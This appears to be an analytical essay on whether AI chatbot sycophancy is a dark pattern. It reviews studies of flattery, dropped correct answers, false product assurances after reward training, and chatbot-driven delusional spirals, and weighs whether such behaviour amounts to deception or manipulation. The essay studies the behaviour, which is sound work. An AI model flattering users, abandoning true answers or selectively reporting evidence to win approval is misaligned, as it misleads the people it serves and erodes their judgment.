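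This account gives a different answer when training didn't select for the flattery. Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy in small open models was there before preference training, and Cortés-Rello attributes it to the text that models learn from. A model that imitates human politeness didn't acquire the habit by winning approval. Its flattery may still have a function inherited from the people who wrote the text, but that function is less directly connected to anything a company rewarded.

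The biggest difficulty with using selection in place of intent is that training selected flattery because it won approval, not because it impaired choice. Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy in which balls of several sizes sit above a series of sieves, and only the smallest can fall to the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy sorts out the green balls, but it does so because they are small. In the same way, flattery could mislead users without having been selected because it misleads them.

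The defence that training rewarded approval, not deception, depends on why users approved of the flattery. A similar defence fails for the cookie banner. Its metric was acceptance, but the pale button raised acceptance by making refusal hard to find. Someone who enjoys a compliment without believing it may press thumbs-up for the pleasure, in which case any misleading effect is incidental to the approval. But someone who presses thumbs-up because a chatbot has convinced them that their weak business plan is excellent approves because they have been misled.

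There is some evidence that approval of position sycophancy depends on a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers sometimes preferred a well-written falsehood to a correction, probably because they didn't know it was false. It is less clear whether approval of praise also depends on a mistake. To test this, researchers could show people flattering and less flattering feedback on their own work, tell half of them how independent experts had rated the work, and then ask everyone to rate the feedback. If people who knew the experts' ratings no longer preferred the flattery, its approval had depended on their not knowing; otherwise, people simply liked the praise.

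### Whether a company can intend what no employee intends

Even if no individual wanted flattery, the company as a whole might have. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can have aims and beliefs of its own when it forms them in a stable way and acts on them. They also show that a group's view can differ from every member's. Suppose three managers vote on three claims, and company policy is to release a version because it flatters users if each claim wins a majority.

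| | Return visits come first this quarter | Flattery brings people back | Nothing else would work as well | Release it for its flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager rejects one claim and so opposes the release. But a majority accepts each claim, so under its own policy the company releases the version because it flatters. List and Pettit argue that a group that wants to be consistent must sometimes adopt a conclusion its members reject. In this example, flattery is the company's purpose even though nobody personally shares it.

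No report suggests that OpenAI voted like this. The April decision looks more like a case of scattered knowledge. The tone team reportedly saw the flattery, product staff saw that users liked the new version, and safety researchers knew of the findings on heavy users. Anyone who had put these together would have had a strong reason to delay the launch. Combining what employees know can give a company knowledge of a risk, but it can't by itself give it a purpose.

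We have to judge the company's purpose by what it consistently acts on, and OpenAI's record is mixed. It withdrew the April update within days, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Yet its managers later asked for more users and greater use of user feedback. This record is good evidence that OpenAI wants people to like ChatGPT and return to it, but poor evidence that the company wants to flatter them.

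### Whether the model can intend to flatter

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a common description of sycophantic models as "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval, which suggests that the models themselves have an aim. Ward and colleagues think their test can detect such aims from behaviour, without any claim about consciousness. They guarantee an outcome in advance and check whether the system then acts differently.

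In one demonstration, a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Because the answer changed once help was certain, Ward and colleagues infer that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

Ward and colleagues didn't test flattery, but their method could be applied to it. A researcher could ask a chatbot for feedback on a weak business plan, then repeat the request with a note that the user has already pressed thumbs-up and can't change it. If the praise disappeared, it had probably served to win approval. Otherwise, it would look more like a habit. They also discuss a game-playing program that had always found a coin at the end of each level during training. When researchers put a coin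 directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end. It had been rewarded for collecting coins but hadn't learned to aim for them. Similarly, a model rewarded for pleasing people might not aim to please them.

Such experiments can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Similarly, a note about a thumbs-up might make a model more candid only because the note sounds like a request for candour.

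The distinction between means and side effects applies to models too. Even a model that aimed at approval would intend to mislead a user only if the user's mistaken belief was a means to that approval. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the user already believes his plan is excellent and checking whether the model still tries to persuade him.

Flattery that adapts to its audience looks more purposeful. Goedecke, in *Advanced AI sycophancy*, suspects that newer models flatter clever people by disagreeing with them, raising objections that are easy to refute. When he followed a model's advice to reorder an argument, a fresh copy of the model sometimes advised him to change it back. This could be flattery, but a model that always suggests changes when asked for feedback would do the same. Training on ratings from different kinds of people could also teach a model to vary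 its flattery without any plan.

Carroll and colleagues offer a more modest concept, the incentive. A model has an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the model's reward in training. Developers can look for incentives in the training setup without knowing what goes on inside the model. Training on approval probably creates an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation.

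But Carroll and colleagues don't think incentives can simply replace intent. A model may never act on an incentive, and a model trying out random answers in training may mislead someone once by chance. They therefore use "intent" for cases where it makes sense to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) draws on the same idea to interpret "purposefully" in the EU's rules on manipulative AI. It distinguishes incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern that serves to cause an outcome.

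A systematic pattern isn't enough on its own to show intent. A supermarket till that always rounds prices up may do so because of a programming error. The pattern is stronger evidence of intent when the behaviour was also rewarded. GPT-4o flattered people consistently, and OpenAI believes that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the flattery. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the model was planning anything. Carroll and colleagues say that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe.

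## Whether flattery works against the user

If dark patterns are defined by their effects, whether learned flattery is one depends on what it does to people. Since 2025, researchers have tested these effects in experiments with several thousand participants.

### Whether flattery changes what people believe

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models told people that they had acted well. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the poster behaved badly. The forum had ruled against every poster in this sample, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. When given descriptions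 of potentially harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of those three numbers. If so, it is a gap in percentage points, and on general advice the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The lowest-scoring model was 38 points above the human rate, according to The Decoder. But the rates for general advice and harmful acts exclude answers that took no explicit side, and a typical model took a side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers to the general questions.

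Several of these models, including GPT-4o, are now old. However, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's personal advice questions, even though OpenAI had trained it to flatter less.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. They didn't know that Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table compares participants who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't, in points on a seven-point scale.

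| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In the non-sycophantic condition, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

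These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because they had no neutral condition. A chatbot that criticises people may make them more willing to apologise, even if flattery does nothing. Cheng later worked on experiments that did include a neutral chatbot, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In one of these, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did.

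That result weakens the case but doesn't overturn it, because blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as feeling in the right or wanting to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had also left out a neutral condition, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. If so, a neutral chatbot may already be slightly sycophantic from the user's point of view, and comparing against it will understate the effect of sycophancy.

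Flattery can also affect political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The conversations also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average in intelligence and empathy. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* noted that the study was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

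There is less evidence about practical tasks. Ye and colleagues cite *Invisible Saboteurs*, a study by Bo and colleagues, as evidence that sycophantic models impair people's performance and learning. According to its subtitle, the study concerns novices solving problems. Novices are plausibly vulnerable because they are less able to tell when a chatbot has approved a mistake.

The main contrary result comes from an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences, described in an SSRN preprint whose abstract Human Progress reproduces. The model flattered people and gave more arguments for whatever they already leaned towards, but on average its advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this.

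A sycophantic chatbot can leave a user less sure of the view it favours. Someone who leans towards taking a risky job may already know the reasons for taking it, so if a chatbot offers four reasons in favour and two against, the two against may be the only new ones. A sycophantic adviser can therefore be better than no adviser, but still worse than a candid one. This counts against the claim that sycophantic chatbots always entrench people's views, but a candid answer is the better comparison for judging whether the flattery itself does harm.

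### Whether the change is bad for people

Becoming more certain isn't harmful in itself. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had judged the participant to be in the wrong, so by that standard the flattery led people into error. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was right. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the sycophantic chatbot was correct.

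A sycophantic answer that happens to be correct is correct only by luck, which matters for autonomy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question. If it would say yes in both cases, its answer contains no information about films, but a user who doesn't know this will treat it as a second opinion.

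Many users seem to treat sycophantic chatbots as sources of independent advice. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment on human and AI labels, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. The sycophantic replies that Cheng and colleagues studied also mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, so users missed a consideration that might have changed their minds. Someone who mistakes agreement for independent advice and hears only one side is less able to judge the matter, even if they happen to be right.

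Longer-term harm is harder to demonstrate. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some held 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while others used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. They didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which they judged their friends, because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them.

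The fall in satisfaction was small (0.19 points), and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups didn't differ significantly on three of the trial's four main measures: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. The last result fits poorly with Rathje and colleagues' finding that flattery raises people's opinion of themselves. On the fourth measure, people in the sycophantic group came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. That shift is clearer than the fall in satisfaction, but it is harmful only if the chatbot gives worse advice.

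The most serious reported harms are delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and reports have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

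Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had poor outcomes, which found sycophantic behaviour in over 70% of the messages. This doesn't establish that flattery caused the outcomes, because chatbots also flatter people who come to no harm. To tell whether flattery contributed, researchers would need the same figure for similar users whose conversations ended well.

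### How a rational user can spiral into a false belief

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether flattery could produce such beliefs even in someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of the claims, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one.

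An impartial chatbot picks which piece of evidence to report at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just made, and may invent it. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, and assumes the chatbot is impartial.

With these settings, each report multiplies the odds on the claim it supports by 60/40, or 1.5. If the user hears 12 more reports for the false claim than against it, her odds go from even to about 130 to 1. She is then more than 99% confident, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot hardly ever caused a spiral, but one that was always sycophantic did so half the time. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies did significantly worse than an impartial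 one.

Spirals still happened, though less often, when the researchers allowed the chatbot to report only true evidence and not to invent any. A chatbot can cause them just by choosing which true evidence to report. When the user voices the false claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it, and the sycophantic chatbot will report that one. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false claim only 40% of the time. By these numbers, once the user is more than about 71% confident in the false claim, a chatbot that always selects evidence this way will, on average, push her further towards it.

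Chandra and colleagues then told the simulated user how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports and let her estimate from its replies how sycophantic it was. Spirals became rarer but didn't stop. The researchers compare this to a known result about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, but each of the 60 incriminated defendants is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so he convicts them all.

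But the forewarned user's risk is small. If she starts undecided and is right about how chatbots behave, including how common each degree of sycophancy is, probability theory implies that she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations. So the model shows that a warning can't remove the danger entirely, but it doesn't show that warnings hardly help. Real people reason less well than this user, which makes them more vulnerable, but they also have friends, newspapers and doctors, while the simulated user hears only from the chatbot.

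### Whether users notice

A warning is useful only if people recognise flattery and discount it. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling.

Users who notice flattery have often tested for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users had proposed ideas they knew to be bad to see whether ChatGPT would object. One tried this with weak start-up plans, and ChatGPT supported every one. Others asked a different chatbot the same question, or presented their own work as somebody else's. The posts show that ordinary people can detect flattery,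 but not how many do, because someone who never noticed it would have no reason to post about it.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested whether people notice dark patterns during an ordinary conversation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten points, the chatbot followed instructions to use a dark pattern. For sycophancy, it complimented the user's taste or instincts and then made a suggestion. Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

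Four-fifths of participants never flagged any of the ten instances of dark patterns. Across all participants, sycophancy was flagged 4% of the time, and the suggestion that came with it was followed 77% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five patterns. The experiment had no version in which the chatbot made the same suggestion without the compliment, so it can't show whether flattery made people more likely to follow it. They may accept most sensible suggestions about Paris anyway. Participants may also have noticed patterns without flagging them. When asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been, they gave average answers a little below the middle of the scale.

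Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested an animated dog that barked when software detected a dark pattern. When people could simply dismiss the warning, they followed 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% without the dog. They didn't flag significantly more messages. Neither explaining the patterns beforehand nor making people write a reply to each warning had a significant effect on either measure. The dog also barked about four times per person at messages where the researchers had planned no dark pattern. It may have made people warier of the chatbot in general rather than better at spotting manipulation.

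Distrust of AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from flattery. When Cheng and colleagues labelled identical replies as human or AI, people trusted the "AI" replies less and rated them lower, but flattery affected their judgment just as much. Some people become sceptical when they spot flattery, but others welcome it, as some participants in the study by Shi and colleagues did. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant who said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

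### The objection that users get what they want

The most serious objection is that a chatbot that flatters its users seems to be serving them if they like flattering answers, as some do even after noticing the flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

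The reasons people gave for choosing the sycophantic chatbot partly support the objection. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may have wanted company more than advice, and got it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek out affirming answers for emotional support, and they argue against removing sycophancy altogether.

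What people want in the moment can still differ from their considered preference, which is what they would want on reflection and with the relevant facts. Someone who eats a bag of sweets, for example, may regret it that evening, but they knew what they were eating and got the taste they paid for. The shop isn't using a dark pattern merely because customers sometimes wish they had bought fewer sweets. If people enjoy a chatbot's praise in the same way, without believing it, there isn't much to object to.

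People might believe compliments from friends, but custom makes this less likely. When a guest says that dinner was delicious, the host knows that guests usually say so and won't base a major decision on it, which protects them both. There is no such settled custom for chatbots, and many users think of a chatbot as objective. Chatbots also often give praise in answer to a request for an assessment. Someone who asks whether their business plan is any good wants to hear "yes" only if it is true. A false "yes" pleases them without giving them the assessment they asked for.

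Infinite scroll, where a social media feed never ends, works without giving users any false belief. A user may welcome each new post without wanting to spend two hours scrolling. Flattery can work the same way. One Reddit user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics whenever they asked, then offered more, which kept the anxiety going. They wanted the statistics each time, but they also wanted a chatbot that would push back, and a thumbs-up button records only the first wish.

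The objection therefore holds when people know they are getting comfort and want it, but not when they wouldn't want the answer if they knew how little it depended on the facts. Nobody has measured how common each case is in ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues came close by offering participants a choice after they had tried all three chatbots, but the participants didn't know that one of them would agree with almost anything. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether people still prefer the sycophantic chatbot after learning about its style or its consequences.

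Users may not have to choose between pleasant answers and honest ones. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made people enjoy the sycophantic chatbots, while one-sided facts made their views more extreme. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not significantly change how much people felt they were in the right. A chatbot that was kind to users and also gave them the other side might therefore keep most of what they like. It could still be hard to build, because models trained to be warm also agreed with more mistakes.

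### What the provider gains

Higher user ratings are the best-documented benefit of flattery to the provider, and the reason users rate flattering answers higher is fairly well understood. But high ratings don't earn a company money by themselves. *Dark Patterns at Scale* defines dark patterns as benefiting the service, and under a definition like that, it matters whether flattery also makes people return or pay.

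Cheng and colleagues state that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured intention. After one session, participants in the sycophantic condition said they were more likely to use the same adviser again for similar questions, by about 13% in two of the experiments. These participants had no subscription to renew, and people often don't do what they say they will.

In the three-week trial, dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of the chatbot. This is weak evidence against an effect on retention, because participants received payment for attending and a bonus for completing all 12 sessions. The money gave people a reason to continue with a challenging chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned.

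Evidence from a real product comes mainly from OpenAI, and most of it is second-hand. The most useful is the report that users were more likely to come back each day with HH, because it comes from a comparison between versions, though HH differed from the others in more than its flattery. The Wall Street Journal linked growth in daily users to one-click feedback, but ChatGPT was changing in many ways at the time.

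There is even less evidence about revenue. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers suggests that it thought some customers cared enough to pay, but they may have been paying for its humour or familiarity as much as its praise. More use doesn't always mean more profit, since a subscriber on a flat monthly price costs more to serve the longer they chat.

Flattery can also put customers off. Many of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues found the praise irritating, and some said it had made them lose trust in ChatGPT. Noshin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust because the agreement seemed fake. Mild flattery may therefore keep customers, while obvious flattery drives them away. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen new users a less flattering version for six months and comparing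 how many in each group were still using the product, and how many were paying.

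## Whether sycophancy is dishonesty or manipulation

A dark pattern usually involves a trick as well as a harm to the user and a gain for the provider. The double negative on a consent form is a trick because it gets people to agree to something they think they are refusing. Flattery might be a trick too, either because it is dishonest or because it manipulates people. But sycophancy takes such different forms that no single answer is likely to fit them all. Four invented cases cover most of the range:

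- Dropped answer: a chatbot correctly tells a man that antibiotics don't work against flu. He replies that he's sure they do, and the chatbot apologises and agrees.
- Inflated praise: a woman asks whether her plan for a luxury spa in a village of 200 people is any good. The chatbot calls it outstanding.
- House survey: a man uploads a surveyor's report, mentions that he is keen to buy the house and asks for a summary. The chatbot describes the new roof and the solid walls but leaves out the damp and the subsidence. Every sentence in the summary is true.
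- Angry message: a woman whose sister forgot her birthday wants to send a message tonight that ends their relationship. The chatbot replies that being forgotten hurts and that her anger makes sense. It doesn't comment on the message.

### Lying, misleading and not caring

A liar asserts something he believes to be false. Someone can also mislead with true statements, as an estate agent does by mentioning only a house's good features. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* adds another possibility, which is speech produced with indifference to the truth. A bullshitter doesn't keep track of the truth, as a liar must in order to avoid it.

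Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a measurement. They ask a model multiple-choice questions to find out how probable it makes a statement, and treat this probability as the model's belief. Then they check whether the model asserts the statement to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its assertions|

If a model asserts what it believes, the correlation is close to +1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar has a correlation close to −1, so its index is also close to 0. The index approaches 1 when a model's assertions have nothing to do with its beliefs.

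Suppose a chatbot always ends up agreeing with the user, as in the dropped answer, and its users are right half the time. Its assertions then follow the users' opinions and are unrelated to its own beliefs, so the index is 1. By this measure the chatbot is a bullshitter and not a liar, even though what it tells the man with flu contradicts its own belief.

The index can fall without the chatbot becoming more honest. If the same chatbot has well-informed users who are right 90% of the time, its assertions will mostly match its beliefs by luck, and the index drops to about 0.2. To detect sycophancy, researchers have to look at cases where the user is wrong.

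Liang and colleagues used the index to study a shopping assistant, Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the information didn't mention the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed much less than its assertions, so the training seems to have made it less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

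This is good evidence that training on approval can separate what a model asserts from what it believes. It is less clear that the model became indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model asserts every statement it considers at least 50% likely, and its beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Its index is about 0.13. If training lowers the threshold to 10%, the index rises to 0.48, although the model's beliefs still determine everything it asserts. The shopping assistant's assertions increased most where its belief was low, which fits a lower threshold as well as it fits indifference. The experiment also concerned sales talk about products, and although Liang and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of bullshit, they didn't measure it separately.

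### What insincere praise would require

Praise is insincere when the speaker doesn't think it is deserved. To call a chatbot's praise of a plan insincere in a similar sense, we would need evidence that the model represents the plan as poor while calling it outstanding.

Researchers have come closest to finding such evidence for sycophantic agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) wrote exchanges in which a user makes a simple claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees or disagrees, with or without praise. To exclude honest ignorance, they kept only questions the model could reliably answer when asked neutrally. It had to rate the right answer about 2.7 times as probable as the next best and give it in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

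They then recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each scripted answer. For each behaviour, they averaged the activity over answers that showed it and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The early layers of Qwen3-30B represent agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity drops to 0.07. So the model carries information that separates endorsing a wrong answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, from endorsing a correct one, rather than having a single "agree with the user" signal for both.

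That is only one part of insincerity. In these tests the model almost never agreed with a false claim unless the researchers intervened, so they mostly studied how it represents sycophantic answers that someone else had written. A model that gives in to a real user might represent the situation differently. It might even have changed its estimate of the truth, which would make it gullible rather than insincere.

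Changing an answer can also be right, because, as *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out, a user's objection may contain valid evidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of one of two possible answers, and a pharmacist who is right four times out of five prefers the other. By Bayes' rule, the model should now be only 37% sure of its own answer, and should switch. If it had started 99% sure, it should still be 96% sure after her objection. A model that knows antibiotics don't work against flu should start out nearly certain, as in the second case, and the man gave it no reason to change its answer except his confidence.

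Praise is harder to test. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that its direction was almost unrelated to both kinds of agreement at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 39 percentage points on average, but the rates of agreement by no more than about 8. They didn't try to separate sincere from insincere praise, because praise has no correct answer to compare it with. They made all the praise absurd by having the user claim to be a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology and the response call the professor brilliant for asking about 18 − 12. The direction they found therefore shows that the model represents praise, but not that it represents the praise as undeserved.

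A researcher could adapt their knowledge filter to the spa plan by presenting the plan to the model 50 times as a stranger's work and asking for a rating each time. If the model consistently gives the plan three out of ten but calls it outstanding when the author asks, the praise is insincere in a reasonably clear sense. If the model gives the stranger's plan nine out of ten, the praise is sincere but the model is a poor judge of spa plans. The Reddit users who presented their own work as somebody else's ran a rough version of this test.

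The ratings might also vary widely with small changes in the question's wording. If so, the model would have no settled opinion for its praise to contradict, and Frankfurt's term "bullshit" would describe the praise better than "insincere".

### Proposals to call sycophancy deception

Some researchers avoid these problems by defining deception without reference to what the system believes or intends. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts Park and colleagues' definition of deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. It classes most of today's sycophancy as "behavioral deception", a side effect of training. "Strategic deception" requires evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its answer for that reason. A chatbot that agreed with a user because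 it represented agreement as a way to get good ratings would count as strategically deceptive, even if its answer were word for word the same as a behaviorally deceptive one.

They also distinguish three ways of deceiving: fabrication (asserting something false), omission, and pragmatic distortion, which misleads through framing or emphasis while staying technically true. Of the four cases, the dropped answer is a fabrication, and so is the inflated praise if we treat "outstanding" as a claim that can be false. The house survey combines omission with distortion.

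Under this definition, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too low is deceptive because it systematically induces false beliefs, though most people wouldn't call it that. Shi, Zhang and colleagues accept a similar result, since they count ordinary hallucination as behavioural deception. But people who accuse someone of deceiving them usually mean something worse than an error, and this definition doesn't distinguish the two.

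Ye and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Under this definition, sycophancy is deceptive because of the beliefs it leaves people with, but most studies of sycophancy measure only the model's answers. Counting how often a chatbot abandons correct answers doesn't measure deception in this sense.

Flattery doesn't always involve false statements either. In the research on human communication that Du and colleagues review, flattery is close to deception but distinct from it. A flatterer may exaggerate, but may also give accurate compliments and leave out the faults. Either way, the speaker tries to please by giving more praise than they sincerely think is due. If the spa plan has a beautiful cover page, the chatbot could flatter its author by praising only that.

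### Five accounts of manipulation

Philosophers agree that manipulation differs from both coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree on what it is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The idea of bypassed reason comes from examples such as subliminal advertising, which would make people buy a drink without thinking if it worked as people say it does. None of the four chatbots does anything like this. The woman with the spa plan reads the praise, thinks about it and draws a conclusion. But the strict version of this idea is too narrow, because it also excludes guilt trips and exaggeration, which almost everyone calls manipulative.

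On a milder view, held by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The house survey fits well, because a reader can't see what a summary has left out. The man could read the full report, but he asked for a summary to avoid reading it. The inflated praise also fits, because the author can see the compliment but not that the chatbot would have praised almost any plan.

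Any summary of the house survey has to omit something, but it doesn't have to omit whatever the reader would dislike. Defenders of nudges similarly argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse this bump. A learned bias falls between an accidental bump and a deliberate one, because no one chooses the particular omission, but training makes the model more likely to leave out unwelcome findings.

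Not all manipulation is hidden. Nagging and sulking are obvious, and they work through pressure. A husband who threatens to sulk makes it unpleasant for his wife to refuse him. Sycophancy rarely works this way, since it makes it easier for people to do what they already want. In the example of the dropped answer, the only pressure comes from the user.

Noggle proposed the best-known trickery account in 1996. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. This account handles the angry message better than any account of honesty, because it covers emotions as well as beliefs. If the chatbot tried to make the woman angrier than a forgotten birthday warrants, it would manipulate her without telling her anything false. But the account requires an attempt, and nobody has shown that a chatbot that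 validates anger is attempting this.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that trickery accounts are based on the wrong test. He describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment herself. Her voters reason well and reach a sensible conclusion, so she hasn't tried to lead them into error. Klenk still thinks she has manipulated them, because she used the arguments to win votes and would have used bad ones if those had worked better.

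Klenk concludes that manipulation is a kind of negligence. Manipulators want someone to do or think something, but fail to choose their method for its ability to reveal reasons to that person. They can therefore manipulate people without intending to mislead them. Klenk cites Marcia Baron and Kate Manne, who have also argued that manipulation can be unintended or at least unconscious. For example, a father may sigh about the empty house whenever his daughter mentions moving out. He might honestly deny that he is trying to make her feel guilty, but he keeps sighing because it works.

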